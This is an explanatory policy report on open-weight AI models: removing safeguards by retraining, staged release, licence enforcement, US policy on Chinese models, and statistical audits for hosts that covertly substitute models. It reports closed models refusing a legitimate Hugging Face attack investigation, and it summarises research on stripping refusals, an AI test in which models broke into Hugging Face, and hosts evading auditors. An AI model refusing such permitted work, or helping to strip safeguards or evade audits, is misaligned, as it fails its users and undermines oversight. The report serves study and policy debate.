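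A released model's refusals are unlikely to make up for the lack of a filter. AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3's limited skill held it back. On 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded on 20 on average. For this comparison, the agencies switched off the service-level safeguards that the closed American models have when the public uses them. Anyone can run K3 without a filter.

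### Testing the copy an attacker would make

If users can modify a model, testing only the released version can be badly misleading. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further in biology, the model scored higher than human experts. The first score reflected the model's willingness to answer, which an attacker could change.

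Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the released model as this attacker might, using OpenAI's best training methods. The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it stopped refusing requests and partly because it learned to use a web browser better. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

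In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures were mostly due to general problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. In simulated networks, it solved nothing without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model fell short of "High" capability, the company's threshold for significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm.

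Such a test can understate the danger, because an attacker may have better data or tools than the testers. Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that this might have helped. The result can also become outdated even though the published weights stay the same, because the methods for improving them and the agent software people connect to them keep getting better. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test a year later and withdraw the model if the result has changed.

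Few developers have reported doing anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten popular families of open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned removing unsafe material from training data, two of them in three sentences or fewer. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of a deliberately modified copy, and none of the ten reported training the model to resist modification or releasing it in stages. Developers may take precautions they don't report, so these counts measure disclosure better than practice. The counts also predate K3.1 Pro.

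### Releasing in stages

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer has good reason to learn what it can beforehand. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to auditors or selected testers, then offers the model as a service, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. While the model is still a service, the developer can watch how people use it, fix its safeguards or call off the release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer might let these early users retrain the model freely, since the aim is to see what people would do with the weights.

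A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a trial period before publication can be worth. Suppose publishing a model brings benefits of 10, but there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that would cause harm of 300. Publishing at once has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5. Now suppose the delay from a trial period loses 2 of value, but the trial has an 80% chance of revealing any flaw. If the developer publishes only when the trial finds nothing, the expected value rises to 4.6. If the trial has only a 30% chance of catching the flaw, the expected value is −2.7, and the developer should not publish at all.

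The trial therefore needs to find the problems that matter. Moonshot offered K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) comes from the period in between. Eleven days is enough time to run benchmarks but not to see how criminals adapt to a model. Criminals who expect the weights soon also have little reason to reveal themselves on a service that the developer can monitor.

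Some proposals would let developers permanently keep some control over a released model. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could use the model without the developer. This slows the model down, because data has to travel between the user and the developer for each piece of text the model produces, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also tie a model to particular secure chips, or encrypt it so that it accepts only inputs the developer has prepared. This encryption currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. None of these is an open-weight release in the ordinary sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently.

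### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the site passed two million models of all kinds in 2025, and that users were increasingly uploading modified versions as well as downloading originals.

Casper and colleagues estimate that people have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. If so, these are a small minority of modified models, and most people who modify models presumably want a better translator or a cheaper coding assistant. But the share is a poor measure of harm, because one good unrestricted copy can serve everyone who wants one. The counts also leave out models that people keep on their own machines.

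Misuse is best documented for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite 2025 research by Hawkins and colleagues and by Kamachee and colleagues on deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and several video generators were prominent among the models used to make them. Casper and colleagues found only a few sentences about safety in these models' documentation, all in the reports for FLUX and Alibaba's Wan. Filtering training data also has limited power to prevent deepfakes, since a model needs no rare knowledge to draw a face, and the person making the deepfake can supply the photographs.

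Nobody has a reliable family tree of all released models. Researchers can compare the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other, but mapping a site as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Most current methods also fail on models merged from more than one parent.

### Whether closed weights avoid the problem

Closed models share part of this weakness because many providers let customers retrain a model through the provider's service. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used this option to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, for less than $0.20. The same approach worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Gomes concludes that restricting downloads does not fix the underlying vulnerability.

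That conclusion goes too far, because the provider of a closed model can still respond. It can inspect the customer's training data, filter the retrained model's output, close the account or stop offering retraining altogether. Inspection and filtering can fail, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. But a provider that misses an attack at first can still stop it later, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

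A developer could also lose control of a closed model if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that data centres could keep out the most capable attackers. A stolen model would come without its filters, and its developer might never have prepared it for use outside the developer's own systems. Safeguards that remain in a copied model therefore matter to developers of closed models too.

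Gomes also argues that restricting open weights may hide risky use without reducing it, as people turn to smuggled hardware, foreign services or unofficial copies. His best-documented example is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. This shows that some buyers will resort to smuggling to get restricted chips, but not how many would evade restrictions on a model when legal alternatives are a few months behind. His point about dependence is harder to answer. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and just 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. Most other countries must realistically choose between adapting somebody else's published model and sending their data abroad.

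Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how ignorance differs from suppressed knowledge, and DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Someone who can only send questions to a service cannot retrain the model to see whether its safeguards hold, or look inside it for the cause of a failure. The same access helps attackers, who can use an open-weight model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. Even so, Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing.

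## Licences and laws that apply to copies

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the technical means of enforcing its usage policy, but it can still attach legal terms to them. Governments can also pass laws that bind anyone who holds a copy, even if the developer doesn't know who that person is.

### Terms meant to travel with the file

An open-weight licence with use restrictions lets people copy and modify the weights if they avoid a list of prohibited uses and pass that list on to anyone who gets the model from them. Google's licence for its Gemma models, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), requires anyone who shares Gemma or a derivative to give each recipient a copy of the licence.

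A firm may use a model that one group retrained for Portuguese, another compressed and a third merged with a different model. The original developer's rules apply to the firm only if all three groups passed them on. The merged model may also come with rules from the second model's developer, and the firm would then have to obey both sets.

Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's 2024 survey published the weights of their main model. Their policies prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for the closed developers. Klyman offers several explanations for why the developers with less control had more rules. Many open developers copy their restrictions from standard "Responsible AI Licenses", which contain long lists. Others have no policy, so they don't count towards the average. Klyman also suggests that a long list may be less of a burden to a developer that cannot enforce it against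 individuals.

Developers have nevertheless presented these terms to governments as safeguards. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on the risks of open models in 2024, Meta and Stability AI both pointed to the restrictions in their licences. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concludes that many such terms are probably unenforceable in American courts.

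### Whether there is anything to license

A licence has force only if the developer could otherwise forbid what the licence permits. Copyright lets software authors forbid copying. If a developer has no copyright in its model's weights, nobody needs its permission to copy them, so it cannot enforce its rules by withdrawing that permission.

Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that weights qualify for copyright. First, American copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office has said that a person who only prompts an image generator is not the author of the picture, and engineers have no closer control over each weight. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. In *Shadow Derivatives*,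 McCabe (2026) also treats weights as functional rather than expressive.

A developer could reply that courts protect object code, which is as unreadable as weights, and that someone who downloads a model copies the entire file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also consider whether a developer might own its selection of training data or the program that runs the model. Developers gather most training data automatically, and the selection is only loosely connected to the final weights. Copyright probably does cover the program, but users can run the weights with a different one.

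*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) agrees that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright but notes that there is no settled precedent. Even if they did qualify, on the paper's reading, Apache 2.0 would leave no room for a developer to add limits on later users, because it grants broad rights without conditions on use and sets out everything a person must do when passing the software on. OpenAI chose this licence for gpt-oss, so someone who obtained the model from a third party could argue that OpenAI's separate usage policy did not bind them.

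### Whether the user agreed

A developer without copyright in its model can still rely on contract, because two parties can make binding promises about something neither of them owns. Most American courts require only reasonable notice of a website's terms to find that a visitor agreed to them. The official download pages for Stable Diffusion and Meta's Llama go further and make users click to accept.

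A contract binds only the people who made it. Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and that one third-party website offered Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. Someone who gets a model this way has no contract with the developer, but copyright would still bind them because it applies to everyone. The developer therefore most needs copyright against the users furthest down the chain, who are the hardest to bind by contract.

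Even a user who did click "accept" may have a defence called pre-emption. In the United States, contract law belongs to the states and copyright to the federal government, and a state-law claim fails if it amounts to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about when a contract does so:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms packaged with a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, so it cannot be equivalent to a right against the whole world.
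- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. The website did not own the lyrics and was trying to control copying by contract.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California threw out claims over the copying of public posts. He objected that X was using mass terms of service to build a private copyright system of its own.

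A licence term that bans training a rival model with the developer's material is mostly about copying, and Henderson and Lemley expect this kind of term to fare worst in court. A ban on impersonating real people or writing malicious code addresses a different harm, which gives a court a reason to treat it as more than disguised copyright. The rules that matter most for safety may therefore be the easiest to defend, if the developer can show that the user agreed to them.

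### Whether anyone would notice

Researchers can track what happens to a model's licence as people build on the model, although a developer can't see what a firm does with a private copy. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licences of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and traced the more popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. They searched the projects' code for each model's name, checked that the code called the model, and scanned the projects for licence files.

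About 19% of the models with a stated licence had one written for machine learning, a category that includes licences restricting use. Projects that used these models had a licence in the same category only 0.4% of the time. Across all links between a model and an application, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms in 35.5% of cases.

These figures probably overstate the number of breaches, because a program can fetch a model from Hugging Face when it runs, without the project containing or distributing the weights. Depending on the terms, the program's author may then not have to provide a copy of the model's licence. Still, the figures show that people who read only an application's licence will seldom learn that the model it uses has rules. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licence information is also missing upstream. In 91,067 of 232,270 chains, or 39%, something with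 an unknown licence led to a product with a definite one. The paper advises rights holders to use contracts or restrict downloads if they need compliance, because a label alone won't ensure it.

A dispute in March 2026 shows how a hidden derivative can be discovered. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A user inspecting Cursor's network traffic found an internal identifier containing Kimi's name. Moonshot's licence allowed commercial use but required very large products to display the model's name prominently. A Moonshot employee publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied. Cursor then acknowledged its model's origin and called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a model-hosting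 company.

Cursor could have prevented the discovery by renaming a file. The name the user found established where the model came from but not whether anyone had broken the licence, because outsiders could not know about a private arrangement. The rule also concerned something visible, the name on a product. A rule against writing fraudulent invoices would be much harder to check from outside.

### Who would sue, and for what

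As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. They cite Stable Diffusion as an obvious test case. Its licences prohibit harassment and similar abuse, and many people have used the model to make sexual images of others without consent, but its developer had not sued those users.

When copies of its first Llama model spread beyond approved researchers in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices under American copyright law to websites hosting the files. Recipients contested some of the notices, copies kept multiplying, and Meta eventually gave up.

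The largest developers can afford to sue over breaches of their licences, but the legal risks give them a stronger reason than expense not to sue. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so a ruling that enforced such terms strictly would strengthen the case against them. Losing would weaken every similar licence.

The remedy may also be limited. If a copyright claim succeeded, a court could order someone to stop using the model, even if they weren't a party to the licence. In a contract claim, though, the developer would ordinarily have to prove its own loss, and it is hard to say what Stability AI loses when one private person harasses another. The victim has lost something but usually isn't a party to the licence. Klyman also cites an argument that standard responsible-use licences don't require people who pass a model on to enforce the rules, and don't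 let the original developer sue those who receive it later.

The terms still have some use. Klyman expects companies to comply because their lawyers dislike risk, and most individuals don't want to do what the policy forbids. The invoice firm would probably respect a licence even if it had little reason to fear it, though its dishonest employee would not read it.

In August 2024, the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The case rests on California's business law, so the city does not need to show that the operators accepted a licence. Henderson and Lemley generally prefer relying on laws rather than licences. They want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are wrong, partly because private terms can also obstruct competitors and honest researchers.

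### Why open source licences leave use alone

Some developers publish models with no restrictions on use because they want the models to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, rejects licences that bar people from using a program in a particular field, and gives business and genetic research as examples. The Free Software Foundation likewise puts the freedom to run a program for any purpose first on its list of freedoms.

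Supporters of this principle accept that people can do harm with software, but they object to giving the author a veto over what others do with it. In Klyman's survey, for example, the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited content "undermining national unity" or "subverting state power", phrases that come from Chinese regulations. If such terms applied wherever a model was used, they would bind a journalist in Taipei as well as a swindler.

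Restrictions also raise a practical problem because they accumulate. Software often combines many components, and each new list of forbidden uses could make it harder to combine them lawfully. Klyman compared which of the 127 restrictions each pair of developers had adopted. Anthropic's list agreed less than 60% of the time with the list of any other developer whose models Amazon distributed, so a company trying to honour all these lists would face several quite different sets of rules.

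Supporters of restrictions can reply that developers know their models could help a stalker or a propagandist, and that a definition written for ordinary software shouldn't oblige them to permit such uses. Both sides can be right about their own concern, because the definition of "open" only limits what a licence may contain, and a government can still forbid uses that the licence allows.

### Laws that do not depend on the developer

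More than 40 of the 127 restrictions Klyman lists concern content that may already be illegal, including fraud, malware and child sexual abuse material. Any laws against those uses apply regardless of the licence's terms. Some newer rules also regulate the modified model itself.

| Rule | Whom it binds | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on modified general-purpose models | Someone who changes a model substantially and offers it in the EU | The EU's AI Office asks for documents or tests the model; other companies complain |
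| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of large image, video and audio generators, and those they license | The provider learns that a licensee has removed the required marking |
| British offence on image generators for child abuse | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | Police search a device or receive a report |

**The European Union** imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much the original used, the threshold is a fixed amount of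 computing power instead.

This test has little to do with safeguards. In the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the simulated attack trained the model on about 300 million tokens of text, compared with 550 billion in its original training. Computing power rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so the attack used about 0.05% of the original computing power, some 600 times too little to cross the one-third threshold. Cursor, however, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, which would mean that its own training used about three times as much as the original, far above the threshold.

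The test therefore covers a company that turns one commercial model into another, but not a hobbyist who strips out a model's refusals over a weekend. This is defensible if the aim is to require paperwork only from firms able to do it. A lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless translation models and coding assistants along with the dangerous copies. But this part of the Act is not a reliable way to keep safeguards in place.

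California's AI Transparency Act concerns a single safeguard, a hidden marking that identifies an image, video or recording as AI-generated. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must require their licensees, by contract, to keep the marking function working. According to the text that Henderson and Lemley quote, a provider that knows a licensee has disabled the function must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's starting date from January to August 2026.

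The duty to stop comes from the statute, so a licensee who argues that weights have no copyright, and that revoking the licence therefore changes nothing, would still have to answer to the state. It is less clear how the duty would apply to someone who downloaded a fifth-hand copy and never accepted a licence.

Detection is the weaker part, because the 96-hour deadline for revoking a licence starts only when the provider knows about the change, and removing the marking also removes the easiest evidence of which system made an image. A provider might recognise a business customer's altered product but would have much more trouble recognising an anonymous copy on somebody's laptop. Revoking that person's licence would not delete the file.

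**Britain** already makes it a crime to make indecent images of children, including realistic ones made with AI. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a program or other electronic information made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

The words "made or adapted" distinguish a model that someone has retrained for this purpose from a general image generator that could be misused. They also let police act before proving that the suspect produced a particular picture. Neither the developer's knowledge nor its licence matters. Investigators still have to find the person, and a private copy doesn't alert anyone. But they already search suspects' computers for the images and can look for the model at the same time.

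An offence this broad can also apply to people who are trying to prevent the harm. A tester may have to make a model produce an abuse image to learn whether it can. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests, so that developers and child-protection groups could check a model before release without committing a crime.

### Washington and the Chinese models

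All these rules apply to people a court can reach. In 2026, the American government faced a different problem because many of the best open-weight models came from companies in China.

The Entity List is a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled goods and technology without a licence. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to it in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms in June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

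In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, responded to Moonshot's Kimi K3 by accusing the company of copying American models through large-scale covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) doubted that distillation explained K3's performance and noted that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did too. Uren also cited reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions of its own.

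An Entity List designation mainly restricts what Americans supply to the listed company, and someone who downloads a published file supplies nothing to that company. SiliconANGLE's description of a designation as an effective ban on American companies' access to a laboratory's models therefore seems too strong, although a designation would certainly frighten many of them. Khawam's point that export controls need a chokepoint applies here, and the government had no equivalent of the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in one night.

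#### The industry letter

On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. PPC Land initially counted 77 signatory organisations, and the copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter argues that open weights reduce costs and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also argues that they improve security, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', many outside researchers can find flaws that one company would miss, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

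The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they think the benefits outweigh this risk. They also distinguish ordinary distillation, which they call a widely used technique, from unlawful extraction, for which they want targeted remedies.

OpenAI's signature was a little surprising, because only days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as both favouring closer scrutiny. Signing did not commit anyone to publishing a model. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

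#### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote that such a government could do this whether or not the model was open, and that the most dangerous model might be a secret one available only to the Chinese army and security services.

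His second worry was that models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, or could pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could be riskier in this respect because safeguards are hard to add, use is hard to monitor, and developers cannot withdraw the models. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not address these risks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

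He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but did not accept its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

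Critics suspected a commercial motive. Before the statement, David Sacks and others had warned that rules presented as safety measures could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but wrote that restricting access might favour big AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The firm wants rules based on a model's capability and risk, which is close to Amodei's stated position.

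Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors were weaker, and its three measures could weaken them without a ban. Many signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and start-ups save money by using those models. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show which claims are false.

#### Where policy stands

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, and that private American companies could still generally use their models. Congress has concentrated on the government's own use of AI. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company,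 High Flyer, from its systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* classifies the rule as applying primarily to government.

Two proposals would extend this approach. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models and software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, and covers derivatives made by retraining, compressing, merging or distilling their models. Neither was law when Zhou wrote.

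The section on derivatives would close a loophole, since a contractor could otherwise retrain a Chinese model and give it an American name. Enforcing it would require a way to tell whether one model was derived from another. Comparing weights can help if the contractor hands them over, but a model distilled from another model's answers may share none of its weights. The Pentagon might have to rely on suppliers to declare which models they used, and penalize those that lie.

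The US government has continued to restrict what Chinese developers can obtain. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports a new Commerce Department rule, as well as tighter controls by American AI companies.

### The premise in dispute

The best argument for restraint is that nobody can undo a release. Once a capable model is public, someone will remove its refusals, and no provider will see how people use it. If an attack takes weeks and the defence takes years, a single release could make the attack available to everyone before the defence exists. Developers should therefore have to show that a model is safe enough before they publish it, because evidence of harm would come too late to change the decision.

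The case for openness is that capable attackers can steal a model, use a foreign one or wait a few months, so restrictions would fall mainly on people who obey them and leave a handful of companies to decide who may defend themselves. Uren gives an example from July 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This required sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

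Both sides accept that published weights cannot be recalled. They disagree about whether giving everyone a particular ability helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The answer may differ by field. A model that finds a software flaw can often help repair it the same day, although users may take weeks to install the repair. In biology, Amodei fears that a model could help someone quickly turn common materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The Hugging Face case is good evidence about investigating a break-in but provides almost no evidence about viruses.

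Even if both sides accepted mandatory testing as a compromise, they would have the same disagreement over what counts as passing. Suppose two models are equally good at designing pathogens. The closed one has filters and monitored accounts, and the open one has refusals that an attacker can remove. If the tester assesses each model as an attacker would find it, the closed one might pass and the open one fail. The rule would then prevent the most capable open releases, even though its wording treats both models alike. Amodei would regard that result as a finding about risk, but many of the letter's signatories would probably call it a ban.

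An American test would also leave Moonshot free to publish in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because an epidemic would also threaten China.

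## Verifying which model is running

A safety test result applies only to the model tested. If a host later answers requests with another model, the result doesn't cover those answers, possibly without anyone noticing. Contracts and laws that name a model have the same weakness. A contractor that promises not to use Chinese models breaks that promise if its host uses one without telling it.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran identical safety tests on official services and on resellers that claimed to offer the same models. In some tests a reseller's version scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official one, and in others it scored clearly lower. A safety researcher who had used only the reseller would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the named model.

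### What counts as covert substitution

In covert substitution, a host secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises. Hosts usually do this to save money, since a smaller model needs fewer chips. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host might also divert requests to another model when the advertised one is overloaded.

Several honest practices also change a model's answers. A host chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. It may add its own standing instructions or compress the model by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). Some services openly route requests between models, as Anthropic does when it passes a flagged Fable 5 request to an older model and tells the user.

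Compression is the hardest case to classify. Cai and colleagues count undisclosed compression as substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats hosts that advertise 8-bit or 16-bit weights as ordinary honest hosts, and analyses hosts with 4-bit weights separately. A contract can settle which versions are acceptable by stating the model's precision as well as its name. For a safety rule, it matters more whether the compressed model still refuses what the original refused, and somebody would have to test that.

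### The statistics of a mixture

A host can replace every answer or only some of them. Let *P* be the distribution of answers the advertised model would give, *Q* the distribution of the substitute's answers, and *r* the share of requests that go to the substitute. The customer then sees answers drawn from the mixture

(1 − *r*)*P* + *rQ*.

An honest host has *r* = 0. To test this, an auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, measures how much the two sets of answers differ, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed the auditing problem this way in *Model Equality Testing* and released a million model outputs for others to use.

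Suppose the advertised model opens 40% of its answers with a greeting and the substitute opens 60% that way. If half the answers come from the substitute, greetings appear in 50% of all answers. If only 5% come from the substitute, greetings appear in 41%, which the auditor has to distinguish from 40%. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap one-tenth as wide takes about a hundred times as many answers. The sample needed grows roughly as 1/*r*², where *r* is the share of answers that come from the substitute.

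Some substitutes are easier to catch because they do things the real model never does. If 30% of a substitute's answers contain a phrase that the advertised model never uses, the auditor needs to see only one such answer, and the sample needed grows as 1/*r*.

| Answers needed for an 80% chance of detection | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The models differ only in how often they greet the user (5% false alarms) | about 150 | about 15,000 |
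| Only the substitute uses a certain phrase | 10 | 107 |

These calculations assume that the auditor knows the exact distribution of an honest host's answers. In practice, honest hosts use different settings, so their distributions differ. If one host's system prompt raises the share of answers with a greeting from 40% to 42%, the result looks just like a host that replaces 10% of its answers with another model's. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the auditor more certain of the 42%. The auditor has to test the service against a range of honest distributions and report a substitution only if none of them fits. This makes false accusations rarer but small substitutions harder to detect.

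A dishonest host that recognises the auditor's prompts can also send them to the real model and everyone else's to the cheap one, rather than mixing at random. Then *r* is zero for the auditor, however large it is for customers.

### What auditors can detect

Cai and colleagues tried most of the obvious methods and found them weak, especially at detecting compressed versions of a model. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open-weight models. The classifiers told the compressed versions from the originals about half the time, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. When asked what it was, a model revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name. Compression barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a common knowledge test, and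 its compressed version scored 77.8%. A statistical comparison of outputs did better on large models when the host replaced every answer, but when only 20% of answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the host no more often than it would flag a host that had made no substitutions.

Log-probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each word was, gave stronger evidence of which model was running than the other software methods did. An auditor can use them only if the host releases them, and in March 2025 several hosts did not. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model's weights for comparison, and even with identical weights the figures vary slightly between machines.

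More recent methods identify models more effectively by choosing better prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes an audit called IRIS that asks a service for random digits or coin tosses. Language models give biased answers to such requests, and the biases differ from model to model. A classifier learns these biases from known models, and a short trial run estimates how many answers the full audit will need.

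IRIS often benefits from the clear giveaways in the second row of the table. For the median pair of commercial models, it could tell a mixed service from an honest one with 95% reliability after about 64 answers when *r* was 5%, and it needed half as many each time *r* doubled, down to 8 at 40%. A stricter version, designed to limit false alarms, used 80 answers. It caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time and raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. That result covers only the 218 of 272 pairs that had passed a check for being distinguishable. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models.

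The audit also estimates *r*, using a deliberately cautious lower bound. The estimate was 0.53 when a substitute model wrote all the answers, and 0.04 when the model stayed the same and only the temperature moved to a neighbouring setting. The method responds much more to a new model than to a small change of setting, but in that test it still missed 22% of the complete substitutions and flagged 8% of the temperature changes.

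A detected difference doesn't prove that a host is being deceptive. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They separated one pair almost perfectly even though both hosts advertised the same 8-bit precision, probably because the hosts' software differed. The test prompts are also easy to spot. A simple filter recognised all 13 plain requests for random output and three of four disguised ones. An auditor can make the test harder to spot by asking the model to begin an ordinary answer with a few random digits.

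API-TAIL is designed to account for honest hosts running the same model with different settings. It assumes that an honest setting shifts all of a service's answers slightly, while a substitute model that handles only some requests adds a few very odd answers. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. A single temperature adjustment removes the shift common to the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that remain very surprising and compares the count with the highest number expected under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

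Mei, Tian and colleagues tried this on 26 hosts that they had reason to think were honest, serving two open-weight models. The highest false-alarm rate for any host was 6.9%. They then mixed in real answers from other models. The results below are for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and answers of ordinary length.

| Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
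| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

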